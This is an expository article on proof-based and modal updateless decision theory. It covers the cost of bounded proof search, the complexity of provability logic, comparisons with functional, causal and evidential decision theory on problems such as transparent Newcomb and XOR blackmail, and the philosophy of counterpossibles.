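A search that stops at proofs of L symbols always finishes. Suppose that the formal language has 20 symbols and the agent checks every string. There are 20ᴸ strings of length L, so each additional symbol multiplies the work by 20:

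| Length L | Strings of that length |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3,200,000 |
| 10 | about 10¹³ |
| 50 | about 10⁶⁵ |
| 100 | about 10¹³⁰ |

A computer that checked a billion billion strings per second would need about 10¹¹² seconds for the last row. Even a limit of 100 symbols is far too low, because the sentence "A() = 1" is longer than that when written out in arithmetic.

A sensible program would skip the nonsense strings and build only lists of formulas that follow the rules of proof. This helps a good deal, but a partial proof can usually continue in several ways, so the number of lists to search still multiplies with length. If P = NP, which few experts expect, a much faster method would exist, because a computer can check a proof quickly.

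The same growth explains why Slepnev's 2010 agent never reaches the proof that traces its own run. The run examines roughly 20ᴸ strings, so that proof is far longer than L.

Barasz and colleagues prove their theorems about unlimited searches and then argue that the same results hold for bounded programs with the right parameters. They do this because bounded versions of their tools exist, and because direct proofs about programs that call each other depend on delicate bounds on proof length, which makes them untidy. They concede that even the bounded programs might need intractably long computations.

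### Why the universe program doesn't determine the limit

The length limit in Slepnev's 2010 algorithm was arbitrary, and no general rule could compute a suitable one from the universe program. To see this, take any program P, and let the universe run P before it pays anything:

```
def U():
    run P
    return 10 if A() == 1 else 5
```

Suppose there were a rule for computing a sufficient limit from U. That is, if PA proves a payoff for every action, then it has proofs of these payoffs within the limit. Let the agent use this rule, so that its search always finishes. There are two cases:

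- If P halts, PA proves a payoff for each action.
- If P runs forever, U never returns anything. PA is sound, so it proves no payoff for the action the agent actually takes.

We could therefore find out whether P halts by computing the limit and checking all the proofs within it. Since no program can do this for every P, no such rule exists.

We can still choose a limit for a particular universe. In Newcomb's problem, for example, we can write out the proofs of the two implications and set L well above their length, but then we have already done the analysis we wanted the agent to do.

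If the limit is too low, the agent may make a bad choice without any sign that something went wrong. Suppose action 1 yields 5 immediately and action 2 yields 10 after a long computation. If the limit allows only the proof about action 1, Slepnev's 2010 agent finds one implication, takes action 1, and gets 5, even though its reasoning contains no error. With an even lower limit, it finds no implications and has nothing to choose from. Similarly, bounded FairBots defect against their own copies when the limit is too low.

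The choice of formal system also matters because it affects which proofs are short. Slepnev thought that any argument that such an agent behaves correctly would have to rely on the exact order in which the agent lists proofs, and he had no idea how to reason formally about that order.

### How hard is provability logic?

Once a problem is written as a modal formula, the oracle is no longer needed, because a computer can determine whether GL proves any given formula. How long this takes depends mainly on whether the formula contains variables.

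In general, the problem is *PSPACE-complete*. This means that it can be solved with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, and that it is at least as hard as every other problem that can be solved this way. A quick method for solving it would imply that P = NP, and all known methods take exponential time in the worst case. Pakhomov (2013), in *On the complexity of the closed fragment of Japaridze's provability logic*, traces the result to Richard Ladner's 1977 work on other modal logics. Ladner didn't mention GL, but Pakhomov says his result is easy to extend to GL.

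Limiting the number of variables doesn't help unless we remove them all. Švejdar (2003), in *The decision problem of provability logic with only one atom*, shows that the problem remains PSPACE-complete with a single variable. Rybakov and Chagrov, in *Константные формулы в модальных логиках* ("Constant formulas in modal logics"), prove the same result and also show that closed formulas take only polynomial time, meaning time that grows as a fixed power of the formula's length. The table compares GL with classical propositional logic and with K, which is GL without its third axiom:

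| Logic | No variables | One variable | Any number of variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| GL | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| K | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

"coNP-complete" means that a computer can quickly check a counterexample to a formula, but deciding whether one exists is as hard as any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.

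The worlds of GL form trees, which we replaced with a line because a closed formula can't distinguish worlds of the same height. A variable can be true at one such world and false at another, so adding even one variable makes the branches matter again. Rybakov and Chagrov use the branches to encode statements of the form "for every value of p₁, there is a value of p₂ such that …". Each "for every" becomes a fork with one branch for "true" and one for "false". Deciding whether such statements are true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. One variable is enough because different patterns of true and false along a branch can stand in for many variables.

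GL is unusual in that its closed formulas take little computation to decide. *Logics with the axiom of convergence* (Rybakov and Shcherbakov, 2025) lists several logics by how many variables their formulas need before deciding them is PSPACE-complete. K and some related logics need none, so the problem is PSPACE-complete even for closed formulas. According to *The closed fragment of IL is PSPACE hard* (2020), closed formulas also become hard to decide if we add to GL an operator for whether one theory can interpret another.

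Pakhomov's own result is relevant to the suggestion that a predictor could use all the true sentences of some level of the arithmetical hierarchy. His logic has a separate box for each level, which covers what a theory can prove with the help of true sentences from that level. Deciding whether a closed formula is a theorem is PSPACE-complete if formulas can use any of these boxes, but takes only polynomial time if we fix in advance how many different boxes they can use. So a formula about a few such predictors may still take little computation to evaluate, even though no computer could run the predictors.

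Questions about all agents at once require variables again. For example, to check whether a decision problem is provably extensional, we need variables for the actions of two unspecified agents. If these are modal agents, we can still use a line of worlds, because a closed formula can match any pattern of true and false along a finite stretch of the line. But we then have to consider every pattern. Rybakov and Chagrov prove that deciding whether an arbitrary formula holds for every pattern is coNP-complete, even with a single variable.

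### Why closed formulas settle quickly

Rybakov and Chagrov decide whether GL proves a closed formula by filling in a table like the ones we used for modal UDT. The table has a column for each part of the formula and a row for each world from 0 to k − 1, where k is the formula's length. GL proves the formula if the last column contains only "true". They put the total time at no more than k⁴.

The table can be this short because each box changes at most once, from true to false, so a formula with N different boxes settles by world N.

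Each row also takes little computation. To evaluate □X at a world, we only need to look at the world immediately below it, not all the lower ones, because □X is true if both □X and X are true at the world immediately below.

The same method works for the equations that define an agent. The procedure for solving a fixed point equation repeatedly substitutes formulas into one another, so the solution may be much longer than the equation. If we evaluate the equation world by world, we don't have to write out the solution.

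For example, the Newcomb agent makes eight tests, one for each pair of action and payoff. A predictor that uses proofs in PA adds a ninth box, so the values must settle by world 9, though they settled by world 4. A predictor that uses PA with the axiom ¬□¹⁰⁰⊥ adds another hundred boxes, for a total of 109, and the values settled at world 103.

That last example also shows a limit of the method. Evaluating a formula takes little work relative to its length if we write out every box. But we can write "1,000,000 boxes" in a few characters, and the evaluation may still have to go through a million worlds.

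### What the Haskell program does

Barasz and colleagues checked their results with a program, written by two of them, that evaluates modal agents in this way. Fallenstein and Soares's addition for modal UDT is only a few lines long, with two nested loops around a single provability test. The user supplies the universe, the default action and the number of consistency axioms, and so can easily try a different problem or a small change to the agent.

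This program exposed the mistake in their whiteboard proof about Newcomb's problem with a proof-based predictor, and their corrected proof agreed with it. A mistake is easy to make here. When the agent tries one-boxing first, it takes one box at world 3 and falls back on its default action only at world 4, so anyone who stopped one row too early would get the wrong answer. The program could also contain errors, since Fallenstein and Soares wrote their addition quickly and asked readers to check the code.

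### More actions, outcomes and observations

With m actions and n outcomes, there are mn implications to test, so the list of answer patterns in *From halting oracles to modal logic* has 2ᵐⁿ entries:

| Actions | Outcomes | Implications | Patterns of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | about 10³⁰ |

Fallenstein calls the construction tedious and says that more compact formulas are certainly possible. The patterns show that a formula exists, but evaluating the agent doesn't require listing them. At each world, we can run the agent's code with the current answers and see which action it returns. Each answer changes at most once, so at most mn + 1 patterns occur. With ten actions and ten outcomes, that is at most 101 of about 10³⁰ possible patterns.

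When he wrote the tutorial, Fallenstein thought that finding the fixed points and evaluating them were both decidable, "unless I'm making a mistake", and hoped that a program could do both in practice. The Haskell program showed that this was possible for small problems.

Observations are a more serious difficulty, because an updateless agent chooses a whole policy. With k possible observations and m actions, there are mᵏ policies, and the agent has to test each one against every outcome. Two actions and 20 observations give 1,048,576 policies. The number of observations can itself grow exponentially with the number of signals. An agent with two actions that receives ten yes-or-no signals has 1,024 possible observations and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, or about 10³⁰⁸. The settling argument doesn't help here, because the number of boxes is now enormous.

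The agent can avoid this when a policy's value is a sum of separate contributions, one for each observation. It can then choose its response to each observation independently and compare only km options. Counterfactual mugging works this way, provided we credit the decision to pay on heads with the $10,000 it brings on tails. But a universe can make the payoff depend on any combination of responses, and then the agent may have to compare whole policies.

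### Finding the formula

All these calculations leave out the hardest step of the modal method, which is to find a formula for each outcome of the universe program and show that PA proves it equivalent to the statement that the program returns that outcome. In the examples, we could do this by reading a few lines of code. No program can do it for every universe, because we can always write a universe that returns 10 only after some other program halts.

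In the modal version, the person who writes the formula has to find the agent's copies and work out what depends on them, and the program receives only the result. The oracle agent doesn't need anyone to do this work in advance, because any proof of what follows from its output already accounts for its copies.

In the simplest problems, where the outcome depends only on the action and the formula has no boxes, writing the formula amounts to listing what each action leads to. Anyone can then pick the action with the best outcome, and running modal UDT on the formula shows whether modal UDT picks the same one. The evaluator is therefore useful for testing decision theories on problems we already understand, but not much use for deciding what to do in problems we don't.

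## How does this differ from functional decision theory and other versions of UDT?

Modal UDT requires someone to write a formula for each outcome before using it, while functional decision theory (FDT) requires a graph. Both theories start from the idea that an agent should choose the output of its decision algorithm, not a single physical act. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) lists Dai's UDT and Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory (TDT) among FDT's forerunners.

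These decision theories differ in what the agent varies when it compares its options, whether it updates on its observations before comparing, and how it works out the consequences. The agent may vary its physical act, its algorithm's output for the input it has received, or its whole policy. The table includes causal and evidential decision theory for contrast.

| Theory | What the agent varies | Does it update first? | How it works out consequences |
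|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | its act | yes | graph of causes |
| Evidential decision theory | its act | yes | conditional probability |
| TDT | its algorithm's output | yes | graph that includes computations |
| UDT 1.0 | its algorithm's output | no | "mathematical intuition" |
| UDT 1.1 | its whole policy | no | "mathematical intuition" |
| FDT | its algorithm's output, or its whole policy | no | graph with a node for the decision function |
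| Proof-based UDT | its algorithm's output | no input to update on | proofs in PA |
| Modal UDT | one action, or a whole policy | no | provability in PA, calculated from modal formulas |

FDT has two entries under "what the agent varies" because Yudkowsky and Soares write their formula for single outputs but prefer a version that compares policies.

The theories also need different descriptions of the same problem. *What is a decision theory as a mathematical object* points out that evidential decision theory needs only probabilities, causal decision theory needs a causal model, and FDT needs a logical model. Proof-based UDT takes source code, and modal UDT takes formulas. When two of these theories give different answers to a problem, we have to check that the descriptions match before concluding that either theory is wrong.

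### One output or a whole policy

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, gives exact definitions of UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1. The agent cares about a list of programs. Let E be a complete account of how all of them run, and U(E) its utility. Let M(X, Y, E) be the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the agent's algorithm returned Y on input X. On receiving X, a UDT 1.0 agent returns the Y with the largest value of

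Σ M(X, Y, E) U(E),

where the sum covers every possible E.

M is Dai's "mathematical intuition". The definition requires the probabilities for each X and Y to add up to 1, but it doesn't specify where they come from. A proof search can supply only some of them. If PA proves that an action implies a particular outcome, we can give that outcome probability 1, but if PA proves nothing about the action, the search supplies no probabilities.

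UDT 1.1 replaces M(X, Y, E) with M(f, E), where f is a policy. The agent finds the best f before it looks at its input, then returns f(X).

Dai made this change because of a problem about two copies of an agent. One copy receives the number 1 and the other receives the number 2. Each chooses A or B without communicating, and each gets $10 if their choices differ. Both would get the $10 by following the policy "A if I am number 1, B if I am number 2". But a UDT 1.0 agent that receives the number 1 considers only what to return for that number. If it believes that the other copy will reason the same way and reach the same answer, it expects to get nothing from either option.

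Modal logic gives the same result. Let a₁ mean that copy 1 chooses A, and a₂ that copy 2 does. The good outcome is ¬(a₁ ↔ a₂). If each copy runs modal UDT's search over its own two options in the same order, PA proves a₁ ↔ a₂. The same symmetry lets two copies cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but here it guarantees that they make the same choice and get nothing.

Now let both copies search through the four policies AA, AB, BA and BB, where the first letter is copy 1's choice and the second is copy 2's. At world 0, the first test succeeds, so they adopt AA and lose. At world 1, that loss refutes the claim that AA leads to the good outcome, so they adopt AB and win. They keep AB at every higher world, with copy 1 choosing A and copy 2 choosing B.

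One reader objected that UDT 1.0 needed no repair, because an agent whose intuition already predicted A from copy 1 and B from copy 2 would succeed. The definition allows such an intuition, but whoever supplies it has chosen the policy for the agent.

The trouble can also arise when there is only one best policy. Suppose an experimenter tells each copy which of two buttons to press. Each copy gets $500 if both obey, $100 if exactly one obeys, and nothing if neither does. Obeying is better whatever the other copy does. But if the instructions differ and each copy believes that they will both press the same button, it expects exactly one of them to obey, so both buttons seem to be worth $100. If each copy runs modal UDT separately and tries button 1 first, they both press button 1 at world 0, button 2 at world 1, and button 1 from then on, and get $100 each. If each tries obeying first, they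 both obey at every world and get $500 each. A search over whole policies gets each copy $500, whatever order it tries the policies in.

### Learning without updating

An agent that never updates can still learn from what it sees, as Dai's urn example in *Towards a New Decision Theory* shows. The urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states the probability that the next ball will be red and receives a logarithmic score, which rewards accurate probabilities. If the first ball is red, an updating agent says 4/9, because four of the nine remaining balls are red.

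An updateless agent gives the same answer. Its response to "one red ball so far" affects its score only in the orderings that begin with a red ball. In 4/9 of those orderings the next ball is also red, so the best policy is to say 4/9.

UDT and TDT agents act differently when a response to one observation affects what happens elsewhere. In counterfactual mugging, a UDT agent pays even after seeing heads, whereas a TDT agent refuses because paying can no longer earn it anything.

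The LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* describes UDT 1.0 as conditioning on the action but dropping the observations. That change can matter even if we keep ordinary conditional probabilities. In a problem called *XOR blackmail*, a homeowner has heard a rumour of termites, which would cost $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor who knows the truth asks for $1,000 by letter. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true:

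- there are no termites, and the homeowner will pay on receiving the letter
- there are termites, and the homeowner will not pay on receiving the letter

An evidential agent that has received the letter pays, because it reasons that paying would mean it has no termites, while refusing would mean it has them. We can instead compare the policies before any letter arrives, with t as the probability of termites. An agent that would pay receives the letter only when there are no termites, so it loses 1,000,000t + 1,000(1 − t) on average. An agent that would refuse loses 1,000,000t on average, so we can conclude without a graph that refusing is better.

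Dropping the observations doesn't help when the agent hasn't observed anything. In the *smoking lesion* problem, a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent doesn't smoke, because smokers are more likely to have the lesion. In FDT's graph, the agent's decision function has an arrow to the act of smoking but none to the cancer, so the agent smokes. A proof-based agent ignores the correlation as long as PA can't derive anything about the lesion from the agent's output. Yudkowsky and Soares use the problem for its historical importance but recommend abandoning it, partly because the agent can't know its own desires.

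### Changing a node instead of an act

Yudkowsky and Soares's agent has a probability distribution P over the variables in its model, and a graph G of how they depend on one another. Let V be the utility, x the agent's observation, and E the expected value. The operation "do" is Pearl's method of setting a variable and tracing the effects forward. The two theories then choose the action a that maximises:

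- causal decision theory: E(V | do(Act = a), Observation = x)
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

In the second formula, FDT(P, G, x) names the node in the agent's own model that stands for the output of the FDT algorithm when it receives that same model and observation. There is no vicious circle, because the agent can have a node for the output before it knows the output's value, and quining lets the model contain a description of itself.

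In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the node has one arrow to the agent's act and another to the prediction. Setting the node to "one box" makes the opaque box 99% likely to be full, for an expected $990,000. Setting it to "two boxes" makes the box 1% likely to be full, for an expected $11,000. A causal agent instead sets the node for its act. That node has no arrow to the prediction, so the agent takes both boxes.

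The formulas also differ in how they use observations. A causal agent that sees y instead of x conditions its model on y. An FDT agent changes which node it sets, from FDT(P, G, x) to FDT(P, G, y), without conditioning on y.

An agent that sets only its act when comparing options may have no stable choice. *Cheating Death in Damascus* considers a person in Damascus who learns that Death will come for them tomorrow. Death has already made a perfect prediction of whether they will stay in Damascus or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and will be waiting in the predicted city. They value their life at $1,000. Let s be the probability they assign to staying, and therefore to Death being in Damascus. A causal agent values staying at 1,000(1 − s) and fleeing at 1,000s − 1. The more confident it is that it will make one choice, the more it values the other. The two values are equal at s = 0.5005, so on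 one account the agent settles there and tosses a slightly biased coin, whose outcome Death also predicts. The agent always dies, and it also pays $1 just under half the time.

In Death in Damascus, an FDT agent intervenes on the single node that represents its decision function's output, so Death's location changes with the agent's action. The agent stays because staying is worth $0 and fleeing is worth −$1. Modal UDT also stays, because Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that staying yields $0 and that fleeing yields −$1.

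### What belongs in the graph?

Yudkowsky and Soares first consider a formula that uses an operator called "true" instead of a graph. The operator would take any logical sentence and adjust the agent's probabilities to a scenario in which that sentence held. One could use it to calculate how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. They don't know how to define this operator, so they require the graph as an input. This gives a usable formula, but the graph has to contain the answers that the operator would have supplied.

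Pearl explained how to infer the arrows in a causal graph from observation and experiment. Nobody has done the same for logical dependence, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. *Cheating Death in Damascus* also leaves two parts of the theory to future work: an account of logical counterfactuals and a measure of how similar two algorithms are.

Soares and Fallenstein explain in more detail why the graph is hard to draw. To give the agent's algorithm its own node, one has to separate the algorithm from the hardware that runs it, then find everything else that runs the same algorithm. The second step is hard if another program is written in a different language or someone has deliberately disguised it.

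Even with every copy marked, we need to know how a change at one logical node affects the others. Yudkowsky and Soares use the sum 6288 + 1048, which equals 7336, as an example of a logical variable. If we set it to 7337, we would presumably change 1048 + 6288 to match, but it's unclear whether we should also change 6289 + 1048 or 7336 − 1048. If we follow every logical connection, we reach a contradiction, from which anything follows, and if we follow none, we are back to a causal graph. FDT needs to follow some connections but not others, and its formula doesn't specify which.

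A related problem is how to choose the direction of the arrows. If two programs provably return the same value, that equivalence is symmetric, so it doesn't determine which way an arrow between them should point. Time order and experiments help to orient causal arrows, but we can't use either to determine whether one mathematical fact is upstream of another.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain why an agent can't avoid impossible scenarios by asking what would happen if it used a different decision function. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has modelled the agent's actual function, d. To evaluate a substitute, f, the agent has to imagine that everyone who predicted d made the predictions that would be right for f. That requires knowing what depends on the output of d, which was the original problem. In Fallenstein's modal decision problems, we can substitute one agent for another, but only because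 whoever wrote the problem has already marked every place where the agent's action matters.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the gap as technical rather than philosophical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is presumably a contradiction. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect. Mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true, whereas an FDT agent in Newcomb's problem can be almost certain that it will take one box and still has to evaluate taking both.

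The wiki's entry quotes Soares as saying that Dai doesn't endorse FDT's emphasis on graphs and hopes instead for a method that conditions on logical facts under uncertainty. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a version of FDT that works this way as a possibility, but point out that no one has defined the conditional probabilities it would need when the logical sentence being conditioned on is false.

### An opponent who copies the agent 80% of the time

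Proof-based UDT needs no graph, but it does need a proof. Soares and Fallenstein give an example in which both methods run into trouble, a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent who takes the same action as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite action otherwise. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the averages are:

- cooperating: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6
- defecting: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

Cooperating is better, though not by much. If the opponent matched the agent less than 75% of the time, defecting would be better.

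An FDT agent gets this right if its graph has two arrows into the opponent's action, one from the agent's algorithm and one from a random variable that decides between copying and reversing. If whoever draws the graph leaves out the arrow from the algorithm, the opponent's action stays fixed when the agent changes its own, and defecting looks better by exactly 1.

A record of 80% agreement between an agent and its opponent doesn't settle whether to draw a logical connection between them. The same record could arise if the opponent runs a noisy copy of the agent's algorithm or predicts the agent from an imperfect model. It could also arise if the two agree only because a common cause gave them similar habits, just as a lesion causes both smoking and cancer in the smoking lesion problem.

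The proof-based agent doesn't have to decide about arrows, but it can't prove that either action yields a specific payoff, because cooperating may yield 2 or 0 and defecting may yield 3 or 1. If a test succeeded, the agent would take the tested action, and the proved payoff would be false if the random choice came out differently. So every test fails, and the agent takes its default action. Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm defaults to the first action on its list, which in their Prisoner's Dilemma is cooperation. The agent therefore averages 1.6, but it would average 1.4 if the list were reversed.

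When we know the exact chances, a simple repair is to have U return the average payoff instead of the actual one. PA then proves that cooperating yields 1.6 and defecting yields 1.4, and the agent cooperates for a good reason. Demski suggested using expected values as outcomes in this way for modal UDT. The repair still requires PA to prove how the opponent's action depends on the agent's.

The repair fails if the opponent is an ordinary deterministic program with an imperfect model of the agent, and 80% is only its success rate over many games. In any one game, the program returns a definite action, and PA can prove which action it is by tracing the program's run. An agent with an oracle finds this proof. If the opponent cooperates, the agent proves that defecting yields 3. If the opponent defects, it proves that defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. It defects in both cases, as a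 causal agent would. The same difficulty arises in the "agent simulates predictor" problem.

An FDT agent can represent such an opponent by adding a variable for whether the model is accurate, as Yudkowsky and Soares do for the predictor in Newcomb's problem. The graph can then represent uncertainty about what a fixed program returns. But if the agent could also simulate the opponent, someone would have to decide whether to keep the arrow from the agent's algorithm.

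### Transparent Newcomb as a choice of policy

The definition of modal UDT allows us to list policies instead of actions, although writers usually present it as a way to choose one action. Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem illustrates this. Both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees whether there is money in the second box before it chooses. The predictor puts $1,000,000 there if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full.

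Let p mean "I take one box if I see the money" and q mean "I take one box if I see none". The possible truth values of p and q give four policies. The fourth column assumes a perfect predictor, which runs the agent's program to find out whether p is true. The last column gives the average payoff with a predictor that is right about p 99% of the time.

| Policy | If I see the money | If I see none | Perfect predictor | 99% accurate predictor |
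|---|---|---|---|---|
| p ∧ q | one box | one box | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| p ∧ ¬q | one box | two boxes | $1,000,000 | $990,010 |
| ¬p ∧ q | two boxes | one box | $0 | $10,010 |
| ¬p ∧ ¬q | two boxes | two boxes | $1,000 | $11,000 |

With a perfect predictor, the formula for $1,000,000 is p, the formula for $1,000 is ¬p ∧ ¬q, and the formula for $0 is ¬p ∧ q. Modal UDT has twelve tests to make, one for each pair of policy and outcome. If it tests p ∧ q first, it adopts that policy at every world and gets $1,000,000. Suppose instead that it goes through the policies from the bottom of the table to the top:

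| World | First test that succeeds | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ¬p ∧ ¬q → $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 | ¬p ∧ q → $1,000,000 | $0 |
| 2 and above | p ∧ ¬q → $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The two policies that give up the $1,000,000 each succeed once, vacuously, and then fail at every higher world. The agent ends up with a policy that takes one box when it sees the money. None of the outcome formulas contains the modal operator □, so the problem is provably extensional when we treat policies as actions, and PA alone proves each policy's outcome. The optimality theorem therefore guarantees that the agent gets the best outcome in any search order.

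We can also see what goes wrong if the agent updates. Suppose that when it sees the money, it adds "the second box is full" to its axioms and then chooses a single action. It now tests for $1,001,000 first, since that seems to be available:

1. PA proves that the box is full if and only if p, because the predictor runs the agent.
2. So PA with the new axiom proves p, which means it proves that the agent doesn't take both boxes.
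3. It therefore proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, because a false "if" part implies anything.
4. The agent takes only one box if an earlier test succeeds, namely the test of whether one-boxing yields $1,001,000. PA with the new axiom proves p and that p yields $1,000,000, so this test succeeds only if PA proves ¬p.
5. The equation is therefore p ↔ □¬p, whose solution is □⊥.

Because □⊥ is false, this agent would take both boxes on seeing the money, so the predictor leaves the second box empty. The counterfactual "If I take both boxes, I get $1,001,000" is spurious here, although it sounds like common sense to someone looking at a full box. The update makes it provable.

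Causal and evidential agents also take both boxes when they see the money, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that an evidential agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing it. They argue that this problem is equivalent to *Parfit's hitchhiker*, in which a driver rescues a person from the desert only if the driver predicts that the person will pay $1,000 after reaching the city. Leaving the $1,000 box behind corresponds to paying the driver, yet many people who would pay the driver would also take both transparent boxes.

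With the 99% accurate predictor, an FDT agent that sees the money sets the node for its response to a full box. It takes one box because setting the node to "one box" yields about $990,000, while "two boxes" yields at most $11,000. Its response to an empty box also matters, since the predictor sometimes leaves the box empty by mistake, and taking both boxes then gains $1,000. Modal UDT has to use the four averages as its outcomes to find this best policy, p ∧ ¬q. It can then prove that p ∧ ¬q yields $990,010.

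Choosing a whole policy does not help with LaVictoire's pair of universes, because they offer no observations and so a policy is just a single action. LaVictoire said his result about them made him unhappy with the name "modal UDT", since the procedure doesn't do what updateless decision theory intuitively should, but the name was already becoming entrenched.

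## Is provable implication the same as what would have happened?

Proof-based UDT replaces "if I did a, the outcome would be o" with "PA proves that my doing a implies o". An agent can choose well this way even if some provable implications are wrong about what would have happened. Soares and Fallenstein give an example in which the replacement fails as soon as the algorithm evaluates a program other than itself.

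### Judging a program that always answers Low

A program can answer High, Med or Low, for payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. This particular program always answers Low. Suppose we ask the top-down search which answer would have been best, and the search tries Med before High:

1. PA proves A() = Low by tracing the program's run.
2. PA therefore proves A() ≠ Med, and so proves that A() = Med implies a payoff of 3, because a false "if" part implies anything.
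3. The search looks for a payoff of 3 first, so it stops at Med and rates it best.

If the search tried High first, it would give the right answer, but only by luck, because it would accept the same implication about High whatever High yielded. Low is the only action it can't overrate, because PA is sound and Low yields 1. So the search is reliable only about the action the program actually takes, and we don't need a counterfactual for that action.

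The failure doesn't arise when the agent judges itself, because the agent then does whatever the search returns. It can't act on a spurious implication about Med, because answering Med would contradict the proof that it won't. With the constant program, the search can return Med while the program still answers Low, so nothing falsifies the spurious implication.

Even an agent that judges itself can prove something wrong about the alternatives. Fallenstein gives a harmless example in a comment on Slepnev's post. An agent provably takes $10 instead of $5, so it also proves that taking $5 would yield $10.

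Soares and Fallenstein find the algorithm's difficulty with other programs "troubling" and doubt whether logical implication is the right way to formalise counterpossibles. We want to judge whether an agent chose well, even if one could argue that a decision theory only has to choose. When we use this method to judge, knowing more can lead to worse answers. One example is the Newcomb agent whose list of outcomes begins with the impossible $1,001,000. PA can't prove that this agent takes one box, but PA with the true axiom ¬□□⊥ can. An observer who uses the stronger theory can therefore prove that two-boxing implies $1,001,000. If the observer runs the same top-down search, it will conclude that the agent should have taken both boxes.

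### What if a theorem were false?

Abram Demski objected to the name "logical causality" because it suggests an answer to questions such as "What if π = 3?" Slepnev's method gives no useful answer to this question. PA can refute π = 3, so π = 3 provably implies everything, as does the negation of any other theorem of PA. The agent's own actions are different because the agent can respond to a proof about them, whereas no one can change π in response to a proof.

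Provable implication is more useful for false sentences that PA can't refute, such as □⊥, which states that PA is inconsistent. PA proves that □⊥ implies "PA proves 0 = 1". It doesn't prove that □⊥ implies 0 = 1, because that would prove PA's consistency, which PA can't do. So □⊥ provably implies some things and not others, even though it is false. The chicken rule works by ensuring that, for each action the agent doesn't take, PA can't prove that the agent doesn't take it.

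Demski's objection is therefore right about the name, but it does less damage to the decision theory, since an agent only needs to compare its own actions when choosing. The objection matters more to anyone who hoped for a general account of which mathematical facts depend on which others. The graph used in functional decision theory requires part of such an account, and provable implication doesn't supply that part.

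### Are all counterpossibles true?

Philosophers disagree about whether a counterpossible can be false. According to *vacuism*, every counterpossible is true, whatever its "then" part. David Lewis held this view in 1973, and Williamson's *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* defends it against more recent critics.

On the standard account, we evaluate a counterfactual by checking whether its "then" part is true in the relevant possible worlds where its "if" part is true. (These worlds are complete ways things could have been, unlike the numbered worlds of provability logic, where a mathematical falsehood such as □⊥ can be true.) If the "if" part is impossible, there are no worlds to check, so all such counterfactuals, called counterpossibles, get the same verdict. That verdict has to be "true", because "if X were so, X would be so" is always true.

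Lewis also had a short argument for the case in which the "if" part X is self-contradictory. As Williamson reconstructs it:

1. If X were so, X would be so.
2. X logically implies Y, for any Y, because X is a contradiction.
3. Whatever follows logically from what would be so would also be so.
4. Therefore, if X were so, Y would be so.

The main evidence against vacuism comes from examples. In Daniel Nolan's example, Thomas Hobbes secretly squares the circle, which is impossible. It seems clear that sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared if he had, but according to vacuism, it is equally true that they would have. Nolan, and later Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno, therefore add *impossible worlds* to the standard account. A counterpossible can then be false if its "then" part fails at the closest impossible worlds where its "if" part holds.

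Williamson replies that first impressions are also unreliable about sentences such as "every golden mountain is a valley". This sounds false, but it is true because there are no golden mountains, and we have learned to accept such sentences. He also denies that vacuism makes counterpossibles useless. On his view, "if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5" is true, but Andrew Wiles couldn't have shortened his proof of the theorem by citing it, because a step in a proof has to be an axiom or already established, not just true.

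He finds it implausible that ordinary conditionals would follow different rules whenever their "if" part is impossible. He also criticises Brogaard and Salerno's measure of closeness, which begins by counting the sentences in a world that conflict with the background facts. It is hard to see how this could work when two worlds each contain infinitely many sentences. The second criticism matters more for decision theory, because an agent in Newcomb's problem has to know whether a world where it two-boxes and finds the opaque box empty is closer than one where it two-boxes and finds the box full. Adding impossible worlds doesn't answer that question unless we also have a way to rank them.

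A proof-based agent can accept vacuism, even though vacuism makes "if I took both boxes, I would get $1,000" and "if I took both boxes, I would get $1,001,000" both true. The agent doesn't choose by asking which conditionals are true. Like Wiles, it can use only what it can prove. Provable implication obeys the rules in Lewis's argument, but it leads to his conclusion only when PA can refute the "if" part. This resembles a moderate position that Williamson mentions, on which some counterpossibles are false, but none with a logically inconsistent "if" part. He notes that few opponents of vacuism stop at this position.

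Another of Williamson's arguments suggests that provable implication isn't a kind of counterfactual. Williamson holds that in ordinary counterfactuals, you can always swap two names for the same thing. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are both names for Venus, so if the Moon would explode if Hesperus did, it would also explode if Phosphorus did. Statements about evidence don't allow this swap, since someone could have more evidence that Hesperus will explode than that Phosphorus will.

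We can apply this test to a program's output. If the agent in Newcomb's problem takes one box, "A()" and "1" refer to the same number. Exchanging them turns "if A() were 2" into "if 1 were 2", which has no sensible consequences. PA permits the exchange only if it can prove A() = 1. By Williamson's test, provable implication therefore belongs with statements about evidence and describes what the agent can establish before acting. *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* attributes spurious counterfactuals to using the "if" of logic in place of the "if" of counterfactuals, and describes the limits of this substitution as unsurprising.

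### Does the supposition have to be impossible?

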